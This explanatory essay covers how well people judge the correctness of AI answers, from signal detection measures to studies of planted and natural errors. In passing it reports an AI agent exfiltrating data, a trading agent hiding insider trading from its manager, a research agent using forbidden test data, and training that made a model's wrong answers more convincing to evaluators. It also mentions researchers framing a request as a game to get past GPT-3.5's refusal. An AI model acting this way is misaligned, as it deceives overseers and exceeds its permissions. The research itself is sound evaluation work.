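People judge models partly by how hard humans find a problem. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offered participants money for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT would solve maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. But for each extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about a third of a point. Other participants, predicting a randomly chosen person's success, lowered theirs by about two thirds of a point.

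On those maths problems, the habit gave participants no useful information. It is more useful where the problems people find hard are also hard for models, as is often the case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes results in which people's estimates of difficulty predicted language models' performance well. In *SciPredict* (2026), models asked to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments did worse on the questions that human experts rated as harder. The link may be weakening, though. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, and their accuracy generally rose with the number of people who had solved a puzzle. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. An evaluator who relied on apparent difficulty would have distrusted its answers to those puzzles.

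The same doubt applies to the models' own confidence, the standard against which Steyvers and colleagues measured people. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal activity, recorded after it had read a question but before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be correct. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were difficult and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Part of the discrimination gap could therefore be a difference in how well people and models judge the difficulty of questions.

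The Irvine data can't show whether people were judging the answer or the difficulty of the question, because participants never saw both a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. In the second experiment, people told right answers from wrong ones about as well with a bare answer as with a long explanation, so they seem to have used little of the model's reasoning. This hints that they were judging difficulty, but they still saw the answer itself and may have been judging that.

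One way to measure how much reading the answers helps is to add a group that sees only the questions and predicts whether the model will get each one right. If this group's AUC is 0.58 and the AUC of people who also see the answers is 0.59, reading the answers has added almost nothing. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests automated predictors with and without the model's response, and the same comparison would work with people.

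Researchers can also hold the question constant by showing some evaluators a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question, then comparing confidence only within each question. Apparent difficulty is then the same for right and wrong answers, so an evaluator who ignores the answers can do no better than chance.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues has this second design, since every question had a right and a wrong answer and the researchers randomly chose which one each participant saw. Someone who judged only the question would have been accurate 50% of the time. Participants who saw only an answer were accurate 44.5% of the time. They did worse than chance because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often matched what participants already believed. When sources were the only addition,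 accuracy was 52.6%. Each of these figures is based on about 616 judgments and has a standard error of about two points, so 52.6% is not clearly better than chance. The eight-point rise is clearer, and judging the difficulty of the questions cannot explain it, because the questions were the same with and without sources.

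## Acceptance rates, accuracy and discrimination

Researchers who conclude that people accept almost anything usually report the share of wrong answers people accepted, whereas those who conclude that people can tell right from wrong usually report whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones. Both conclusions can be true of the same evaluators, because people who trust right answers more can still accept most wrong ones if their threshold for accepting an answer is low.

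In one imaginary study, A, people accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. In another, B, they accept 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. People in study B reject more of the wrong answers, but they also reject 40% of the right ones, compared with 10% in study A. A newspaper that reported study A as "People fall for most AI errors" and study B as "People catch most AI errors" would leave out this difference in how often people reject right answers.

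Accuracy doesn't show which group is better at the task, because the ranking depends on the base error rate. If 20% of the answers are wrong, people are correct 78% of the time in study A and 62% in study B. If half are wrong, the figures are 60% and 65%. The differences between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers (20 points in study A and 30 in study B) aren't comparable either, because a percentage point is harder to gain near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the scale.

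### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, a model of how people tell two kinds of thing apart. The model assumes that answers vary in how correct they seem to the evaluator, and that some wrong answers seem more correct than some right ones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

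For right answers, the impressions follow a bell curve centred on d′/2. For wrong answers, they follow an equally wide curve centred on −d′/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the distance between their centres, d-prime, is a number of standard deviations. The evaluator accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a cut-off, c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

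acceptance of right answers = Φ(d′/2 − c)

acceptance of wrong answers = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two equations for a memory test, in which people say whether they have seen an item before.

The function z reverses Φ, turning a share back into a position on the curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Applying z to both equations gives d′/2 − c for right answers and −d′/2 − c for wrong ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d-prime, and adding them leaves −2c:

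d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

The cut-off c measures the evaluator's threshold for accepting an answer. The higher c is, the less doubt the evaluator needs to reject it.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% (z = 1.28) | 60% (z = 0.25) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% (z = 0.52) | 30% (z = −0.52) |
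| d-prime | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Cut-off c | −0.90 | 0.14 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.71 |

People in the two studies are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people in study A used study B's cut-off, they would accept about 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, as people in study B did.

The distinction matters most when researchers test a remedy. A warning that cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 30% may also have cut acceptance of right answers, so its success can't be judged without measuring both. This problem has already arisen in misinformation research on Bad News, an online game meant to teach players to recognise fake news. In one experiment, participants judged both false and true tweets, but the published report left out the three true ones. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included the true tweets and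 reanalysed this and four other data sets. They found that the game had made players more willing to call tweets false without making them better at telling false from true.

*Re-examining the bad news game* reports that in the experiment with the missing tweets, the players' threshold shifted by 0.47 standard deviations, while their discrimination improved by a statistically insignificant 0.09. It also reports results from a much larger online sample of about 14,000 people, in which discrimination improved by 0.17 but the threshold shifted by 0.40.

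### What confidence ratings add

A study that only asks people to accept or reject answers measures them at a single cut-off. If people also rate their confidence, researchers can apply several cut-offs to the same judgments. Suppose evaluators sort 100 right and 100 wrong answers into three groups:

| Evaluator's rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sure it is right | 60 | 30 |
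| Leaning towards right | 30 | 40 |
| Thinks it is wrong | 10 | 30 |

The same judgments from these people can produce the results of either study, depending on what counts as acceptance. If only "sure" counts, they accept 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, as in study B. If "leaning" counts too, they accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, as in study A.

Each cut-off gives a point on a graph, with the acceptance rate for wrong answers on the horizontal axis and the rate for right answers on the vertical axis. Joining the points gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the AUC.

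Under the bell-curve model, AUC follows from d-prime. If a reader's impression of a random wrong answer is subtracted from their impression of a random right one, the difference is d-prime on average. Its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of the two impressions add. The right answer seems better whenever the difference is above zero, so AUC = Φ(d′/√2). By the same formula, the AUC of 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues measured for people who read GPT-3.5's usual explanations corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.32, less than half the d-prime in studies A and B.

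A coarse rating scale lowers AUC because it forces evaluators to give the same rating to answers they could have ranked. With the three ratings in the table, the area under the straight lines joining the points is 0.675. With only "accept" and "reject", it is 0.60 at study A's cut-off and 0.65 at study B's. The bell-curve formula gives about 0.70 at both cut-offs because it fills in the missing part of the curve. Researchers who compare an AUC from a 100-point slider with one from two buttons may therefore find a difference that comes only from the scale.

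The formula's weakness is its assumption that right and wrong answers vary equally in how right they seem. Wrong answers may well vary more, since some are absurd and others nearly perfect. Suppose impressions of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, impressions of right answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 1 apart. A lenient evaluator who accepts 90% of the right answers will accept 57% of the wrong ones, and the formula gives a d-prime of 1.09. If the same evaluator becomes stricter and accepts 60% of the right answers and 31% of the wrong ones, the formula gives 0.75, even though only the threshold has changed.

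Researchers can't tell from a single pair of acceptance rates whether this is happening, but they can from confidence ratings. If they plot z for the right answers against z for the wrong ones at each cut-off, the slope equals the spread of the wrong answers divided by the spread of the right ones. In the table of three ratings the slope is 0.98, which is close to 1, so the equal-spread assumption fits.

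### Where AUC misleads

AUC summarises all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how much harm results from the one people actually use. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. People in study A accept 14 of the wrong answers and reject 8 of the right ones, while people in study B accept 6 of the wrong answers and reject 32 of the right ones. The two AUCs are nearly identical, but study B's threshold is probably better for answers about drug doses and study A's for film recommendations. Researchers who care about harm therefore have good reason to report the acceptance rate for wrong answers as well as AUC.

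Pooling judgments from different people can understate how well each person distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one evaluator gives right answers 80% confidence and wrong ones 60%, and another gives them 50% and 30%. Each evaluator separates right from wrong perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the first is more confident in wrong answers than the second is in right ones.

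An average near chance can also hide a few people who are good at the task. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, and checked for this by calculating d-prime for each participant. If someone accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a response to the number of acceptances and one to the number of trials, so accepting ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, and z is 1.69. Accepting 100 out of 100 gives a z of 2.58. Individual scores from a handful of trials therefore depend heavily on how many trials there were.

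Pooling different kinds of question can make people look better at detecting errors than they are, for much the same reason that judging a question's difficulty can. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 trivia questions and 50 of 100 puzzles right. An evaluator who gives every trivia answer 90% confidence and every puzzle answer 50% has an AUC of 0.74 overall but 0.5 within each set.

When Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating a model's confidence in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they avoided this by calculating AUC within each data set and then averaging. They also excluded sets with fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones. In one excluded set, the model made only two errors in 60 questions. One estimator scored 1.00 on that set and a version of it without access to the model's reasoning scored 0.53, but both scores depended on where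 the two wrong answers fell in the ranking.

People can be perfectly calibrated without being able to pick out errors, and can also pick out errors while being poorly calibrated. Someone who rates every right answer 51% likely to be correct and every wrong answer 49% has very poor calibration but a perfect AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Telling people how often a model is right might therefore correct their overconfidence without helping them find any errors. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which the calibration and discrimination of models' own confidence scores were only weakly correlated.

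### Measures of "appropriate reliance"

Many experiments on AI advice use a different set of measures, based on "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that simply counting how often people do this is a problem, because someone who ends up with the same answer as the AI may have reached it alone. The researchers therefore ask participants for an answer before showing the advice, let them revise it, and analyse only the cases where the first answer differed from the AI's.

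Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer and got correct advice switched to the correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with the correct answer and got wrong advice kept their answer. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

To test the measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

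| | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Without highlighting, participants kept their right answer 71.9% of the time when the advice was wrong, so they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They switched to right advice only slightly more often, 29.6% of the time. Treating these switches as acceptances gives a d-prime of about 0.04, which is almost no discrimination. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that people without highlighting were good at recognising wrong advice, but the participants mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

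With highlighting, the two switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which gives a d-prime of about 0.23. Accuracy after the advice rose by 2.5 points with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points without it. This difference was statistically significant and is better evidence that the highlighting helped. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for people who do better with advice than either they or the AI would do alone, and neither group met this standard.

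Other experiments show that these scores can easily mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A change in people's threshold for accepting advice would be enough to produce this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

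Researchers also define reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions. Suppose someone gives a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and keeps the wrong answer. Under the oldest definition this is over-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues leave it out, and under a third it is "detrimental reliance". Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so at least five reported how often people followed wrong advice without reporting how often they ignored right advice.

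### What a rational decision-maker would do

All these measures score reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that people have to decide before they know this. Following an adviser who is right nine times out of ten is usually sensible, even though it means following some wrong advice. Counting mistakes also gives a close call the same weight as an obvious blunder.

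Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gives a clear reason on 70 of them and is right on 63 of those. Its reason is weak on the other 30, where it is right nine times and the person 21 times. Someone who always followed the AI would get 72 questions right. The ideal decision-maker would follow it only when its reason was clear, and would get 63 + 21 = 84 right.

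Suppose the real person follows the AI on 80 questions, 65 with clear reasons and 15 with weak ones, and gets 74 right on average. By the usual count they make 17 errors of over-reliance and nine of under-reliance, which might lead a researcher to advise them to trust the AI less, but even the ideal decision-maker would make 16 errors by that count. If the person had followed the AI equally often but chosen the best 80 questions for it, they would have got 80 right. They therefore lost four right answers by following the AI too often and six by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss, and divide each by the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources, which here is 84 − 72 = 12.

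Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo's team agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this hurt their performance very little and that nearly all the avoidable loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

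The size of that discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. The main analysis assumes that they could work out from each question whether the AI was right. This generous assumption inflates the loss. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they gave the ideal decision-maker less detailed information.

In both their method and the one by Schemmer and colleagues, people must answer before they see the advice. Answering first may make people more critical, so the results may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question.

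### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

The experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how much an overall accuracy figure can leave out. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions to test whether people and models together could catch more problems than either alone.

They began with more than 40 existing sets of test questions. To qualify, a set had to resemble real work in AI safety, be available, and have reference labels that were at least 90% accurate. A screening model also had to score below 70% on a sample, because people have little to correct when a model is nearly perfect. This requirement excluded the most sets, including one on finding hidden flaws in computer code, where the model scored 95.8%. The chosen sets therefore over-represent questions that models find hard.

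Eight sets remained. In the largest, with 1,227 questions, people marked each proposed answer to a question about a culture as true or false. In others, they decided whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The rest covered factual questions, reasoning, bias and suspicious behaviour by AI agents.

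Raters on Prolific answered the questions in one of three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, in random order and without the model's confidence. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

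| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Smaller questions from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet's help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions that Sonnet alone got right, which added 4.8 points to overall accuracy. It lowered their accuracy by 16.1 points on the rest, which subtracted 5.6 points. Researchers who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the large drop on questions the model got wrong.

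On many of the tasks, raters answered the question themselves instead of judging someone else's answer, so 36.7% and 20.6% are not catch rates. Raters without help never saw a model's answer, and the 36.7% is the share of Sonnet's failures that people could get right on their own. The table also can't be converted into d-prime, because on questions with more than two possible answers, a rater who was wrong when the model was wrong may have made a different mistake.

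Shi and colleagues call their comparisons "observational" because they ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record that they assigned people at random. The raters in one condition may have been more able or careful than those in another. The models' answers in testing determined which questions counted as "wrong", but the assistants didn't always give raters the same answers. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web during testing but not while helping raters.

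Still, the pattern is large and appears with both kinds of help. It also appears when the eight sets are weighted equally and each rater is counted separately. In that analysis, individual accuracy on the questions the model got wrong was 12.6 points lower with Sonnet's help and 10.8 points lower with Gemini's.

The robot tasks come closest to error detection, because raters had to refuse unsafe plans and accept safe ones. On detailed unsafe plans, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. On safe plans, accuracy rose with help. Raters with help were more willing to accept both safe and unsafe plans, as one would expect if their threshold for accepting a plan had shifted.

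Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among Sonnet's suggestions. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one on the questions about deception, and 16% on those about users' preferences. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, but the reasons given for each answer may have revealed it. In one case, the reason for the right answer began "one could argue", while the reason for the wrong one was stated without hedging.

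Raters can accept a model's answer while doubting it, and their verdicts alone don't record the doubt. In one deception question, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager about the tips but denied having acted on them directly. The reference label was "not deceptive". All three raters without help agreed with the label, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions chose its top answer, "deceptive", but with confidence of only 50%, 25% and 50%.

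Some apparent over-reliance came from doubtful labels. On one transcript, raters appeared to be wrong to agree with the model that an AI agent was suspicious. But when Shi and colleagues read the transcript, they found that the agent had smuggled data out. The label seemed to be based on whether the agent had completed its secret task, not whether it had behaved suspiciously.

Unequal group sizes nearly reversed one result based on majority votes. An earlier version of the data had about seven answers per factual question from people without help and about three from people with help. Larger groups vote more accurately. If each person is right 60% of the time and answers independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. The people without help therefore looked better only because more of them had answered each question, until the researchers removed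 the extra answers.

People without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the person and the model across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better overall. Agreement among the raters predicted whether the group was right with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence in its own answers.

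An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that help needn't make people worse at correcting a model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini on questions where the model had little confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

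## Natural errors and planted errors

In the study by Shi and colleagues, some raters who seemed to trust the model too much had only disagreed with a doubtful label. The risk of mistaking disagreement for overtrust is greatest with natural errors, because experts may not agree that they are errors. Planted errors mostly avoid this problem, and researchers can produce as many as they need and choose how hard they are to notice. But researchers don't know whether people would notice real errors as often as planted ones.

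Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, for instance if an altered figure conflicts with the next sentence. They may also be harder to spot, because editing one step of a sound answer leaves the rest sound, whereas a model that has misread a question may make several errors, any of which the reader could notice. Which kind is easier to spot depends on how researchers planted the errors, and their methods have varied widely.

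### Errors written to order

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) varied how blatant the errors were. The researchers took 54 general-knowledge questions from an existing collection and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each. The first was a genuine answer, which they checked against other sources. The second contained a "minor" hallucination, meaning subtle fabrications that a reader would not notice at once, and the third a "major" one, meaning substantial, noticeable fabrications. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for false answers, so the researchers presented the task as a game. In one example, the genuine answer gave a colour as white, the minor version changed it to pale violet, and the major version changed it to neon green and added the claim that space agencies were keeping it secret.

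The researchers recruited 507 people through Prolific and analysed the ratings of 419 after discarding unreliable submissions. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each type, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A false answer counted as detected if the rating was 1 or 2, and a genuine answer counted as recognised if it was 4 or 5.

| Type of answer | Average rating | Judged correctly |
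|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.99 | 72% |
| Minor hallucination | 3.21 | 29% |
| Major hallucination | 2.43 | 53% |

A rating of 3 meant "unsure" and always counted as a failure, so someone who clicked at random would have been right 40% of the time. Participants did worse than that on the minor errors, but their average rating was close to "unsure", so many may have had doubts that earned no credit.

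The same people caught nearly twice as many errors when the researchers had asked the model for noticeable ones. The overall catch rate would have been about 33% if four in five of the false answers had been minor, and about 48% if four in five had been major. A reader who saw only one of these figures might take it as a measure of how well people detect errors, although the difference between the figures comes entirely from the instructions to the model.

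For half of the participants, every answer also carried a warning that it might be inaccurate. The warning raised detection of minor errors from 25% to 32% and of major errors from 48% to 57%, while the average rating of genuine answers stayed at about 4. So participants became better at telling false answers from genuine ones, not just more suspicious. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon made no difference to trust, so the benefit of a warning may depend on its form or on how blatant the errors are.

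Even the labels of planted errors need checking. Nahar and colleagues used two models to confirm that neither false version implied the genuine answer, and dropped any question that failed. But a true answer that leaves out part of the genuine one doesn't imply it either, so the test doesn't prove that every planted answer was false.

### Thirty-six alterations in a research paper

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors that were much harder to find. They had built an AI system that carries out scientific projects and records every step. To test whether these records help people find mistakes, they had AI write a research paper about one of the system's projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and then hid false claims in the paper.

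Language models proposed 75 alterations and labelled each one easy, medium or hard to find. The researchers kept 36 after removing first the easy ones, then the duplicates and those that would have been almost impossible to find in the time available, such as small numerical changes within a margin of error.

Eight people had an hour each to review the paper as they would for a conference. Four had only the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also had the project's records and an AI assistant that could search them. Reviewers got credit only if they named the specific claim that the researchers had altered, so a general complaint about the statistics did not count.

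| | Paper and code only | With records and AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Catch rate | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement. The ratio is correct, but it compares 14 detected errors with one, and it would have halved if the weaker group had found a second error. Reviewers with an AI assistant still missed about nine in ten of the planted errors, which may be the more surprising result.

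These catch rates can't be compared with those of Nahar and colleagues, whose participants judged short answers one at a time. The catch rates here also depend on which errors the researchers removed. Suppose reviewers would catch 90% of 40 easy errors, 30% of 40 moderately hard ones and none of 20 nearly impossible ones. They would catch 48% of all 100, but only 30% if the researchers kept just the moderately hard errors. With a different mix of errors, keeping only the moderately hard ones could raise the rate.

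The scoring also gives no credit for finding the AI's own mistakes. Of the 54 problems that reviewers reported, 39 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been false alarms, but others may have been real flaws in the paper, which an AI had written about an AI's research. The system did make serious mistakes. In a later round of the project, which the paper did not cover, it downloaded test data that it had been told to avoid, and the researchers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

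Queen and colleagues also ran an automated test that helps show whether planted errors can be detected from the text alone. They altered 25 of 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, then asked an AI auditor to identify the altered ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alterations found with the share of accusations that were correct and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the research records but 0.268 with only the report, so the alterations apparently left few clues in the wording. Other researchers who plant errors could run a similar check. An evaluator who can pick out the altered claims without any means of verifying them is probably reacting to clumsy editing.

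### Doctors and drafted replies

Researchers can also plant errors in a task that people already do at work. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it in the simulation. The researchers then checked whether the edits had removed the errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

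According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately address the errors, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them. Since the share of missed errors was larger than the share of unedited drafts, some doctors must have edited a draft but left its error in place. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

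These doctors were doing a familiar task, and nobody asked them to rate each draft as right or wrong, so the result is more relevant to practice than a quiz result would be. Still, the researchers chose the errors and included them in 22% of the drafts.

Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, describes a study of replies drafted by GPT-4 in which the errors were natural. Doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if left unedited, and that 0.6% carried a risk of death. The most common reason was that the draft did not tell the patient to seek medical care urgently.

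An omission like this is hard to imitate by altering a claim, because every sentence in the draft may be true. A doctor who checks each statement for accuracy could still approve the draft. If omissions are common among a model's real mistakes, an experiment that plants only false statements may overestimate how many errors people catch in practice.

### Errors that experts have to find

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, show how much work it takes to label natural errors. They had AI systems work through patients' cases in stages, deciding at each stage on tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. Clinicians then judged the decisions using only the evidence available at each stage, although they knew the final diagnosis. In the hospital cases, the most common failure they identified was omitting an urgent action (42%).

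In a pilot study, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 decisions. The researchers measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

| Question about the decision | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Does it contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Is it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 |

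If the annotators answered "yes" half the time, two of them would agree on 50% of the decisions by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is 50 percentage points. A kappa of 0.28 would therefore mean that they agreed on 50 + 0.28 × 50 = 64% of the decisions, and a kappa of 0.04 would mean 52%.

This probably understates how well clinicians agree in general. An AI judge had already flagged all 50 decisions as faulty, so few were plainly sound and easy to agree on. But an experiment on error detection needs reference labels for decisions like these. If one expert's verdict is the label and another expert is an evaluator, they will often disagree, and the experiment will record each disagreement as a missed error or a false alarm.

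For their main study, Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 1,372 decisions. Senior physicians reviewed the 23% of decisions on which the annotators differed widely or disputed a critical action. Agreement depended heavily on the question. On a scale similar to kappa, it was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 for the clinical validity of a decision, and 0.23 for its potential harm. Researchers can therefore get more consistent labels by asking only about the final diagnosis, but they then lose most of the decisions leading up to it.

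Having an AI label the errors would be much cheaper, but in this study the AI judge rated 50% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 150 errors that the AI judge had flagged and confirmed only 84. If a researcher had used all 150 flags as reference labels, a participant whose judgment always matched the clinicians' would have had a catch rate of 56%.

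Researchers could instead keep only the errors that every expert agrees on. The labels would be more reliable, but the remaining errors would tend to be obvious, so the catch rate would rise even if the evaluators were no better at finding mistakes.

### Bugs inserted and bugs found

The best-known study to use both kinds of error is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which Nat McAleese and colleagues trained models to critique code written by ChatGPT. For one set of tests, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code by hand and described each one as if they had found it during a review. For another, the researchers used natural bugs that human raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers.

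People preferred the models' critiques of code with natural errors to human critiques in 63% of cases. The researchers also found that the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. But they warned that the inserted bugs differed considerably from those that models make naturally.

The natural bugs were also a biased sample, because somebody had already caught each one. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. Reviewers catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so their true catch rate is 50%. The first reviewer finds 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and these become the test set. A second, equally able reviewer then catches 32 of the easy errors and two of the hard ones, or 68% of the set. The second reviewer looks much better than the first only because the test leaves out the 50 errors that the first reviewer missed, 40 of them hard.

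McAleese and colleagues had evidence that many such errors exist. Their models found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

Planted errors can help estimate how many natural errors nobody has found. Software engineers have long done this by inserting a known number of bugs into a program. If reviewers find 10 of 20 inserted bugs and also find 15 real ones, they appear to catch half of all bugs, so the program probably had about 30 real ones. But this assumes that real and inserted bugs are equally easy to find, and researchers who plant errors usually don't know whether that is true. If reviewers catch only a quarter of the real bugs, there were 60, and 45 of them are still in the program.

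### The same model before and after training

Wen and colleagues used natural errors but avoided most disputes over labels by choosing tasks with checkable answers. They compared the mistakes a model made before and after training on human feedback. Their main result is that the training made the model's mistakes harder to catch.

Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged the answers to the reading questions. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who had experience with Python judged the programs. The readers could consult the passage, and the programmers could run the code on their own tests. Both groups worked under a time limit and judged answers to 250 questions per task from each version of the model, without knowing which version had produced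 an answer.

During training, an automated scorer replaced human raters, and the model learned to write answers that scored well. The researchers tried two scorers for the reading questions, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programs, the score depended on passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

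The table gives the acceptance rate for wrong answers, calculated on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and the share of all judgments that were mistaken.

| | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer trained on similar questions | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, scorer trained on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
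| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, evaluators accepted more of the model's answers, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

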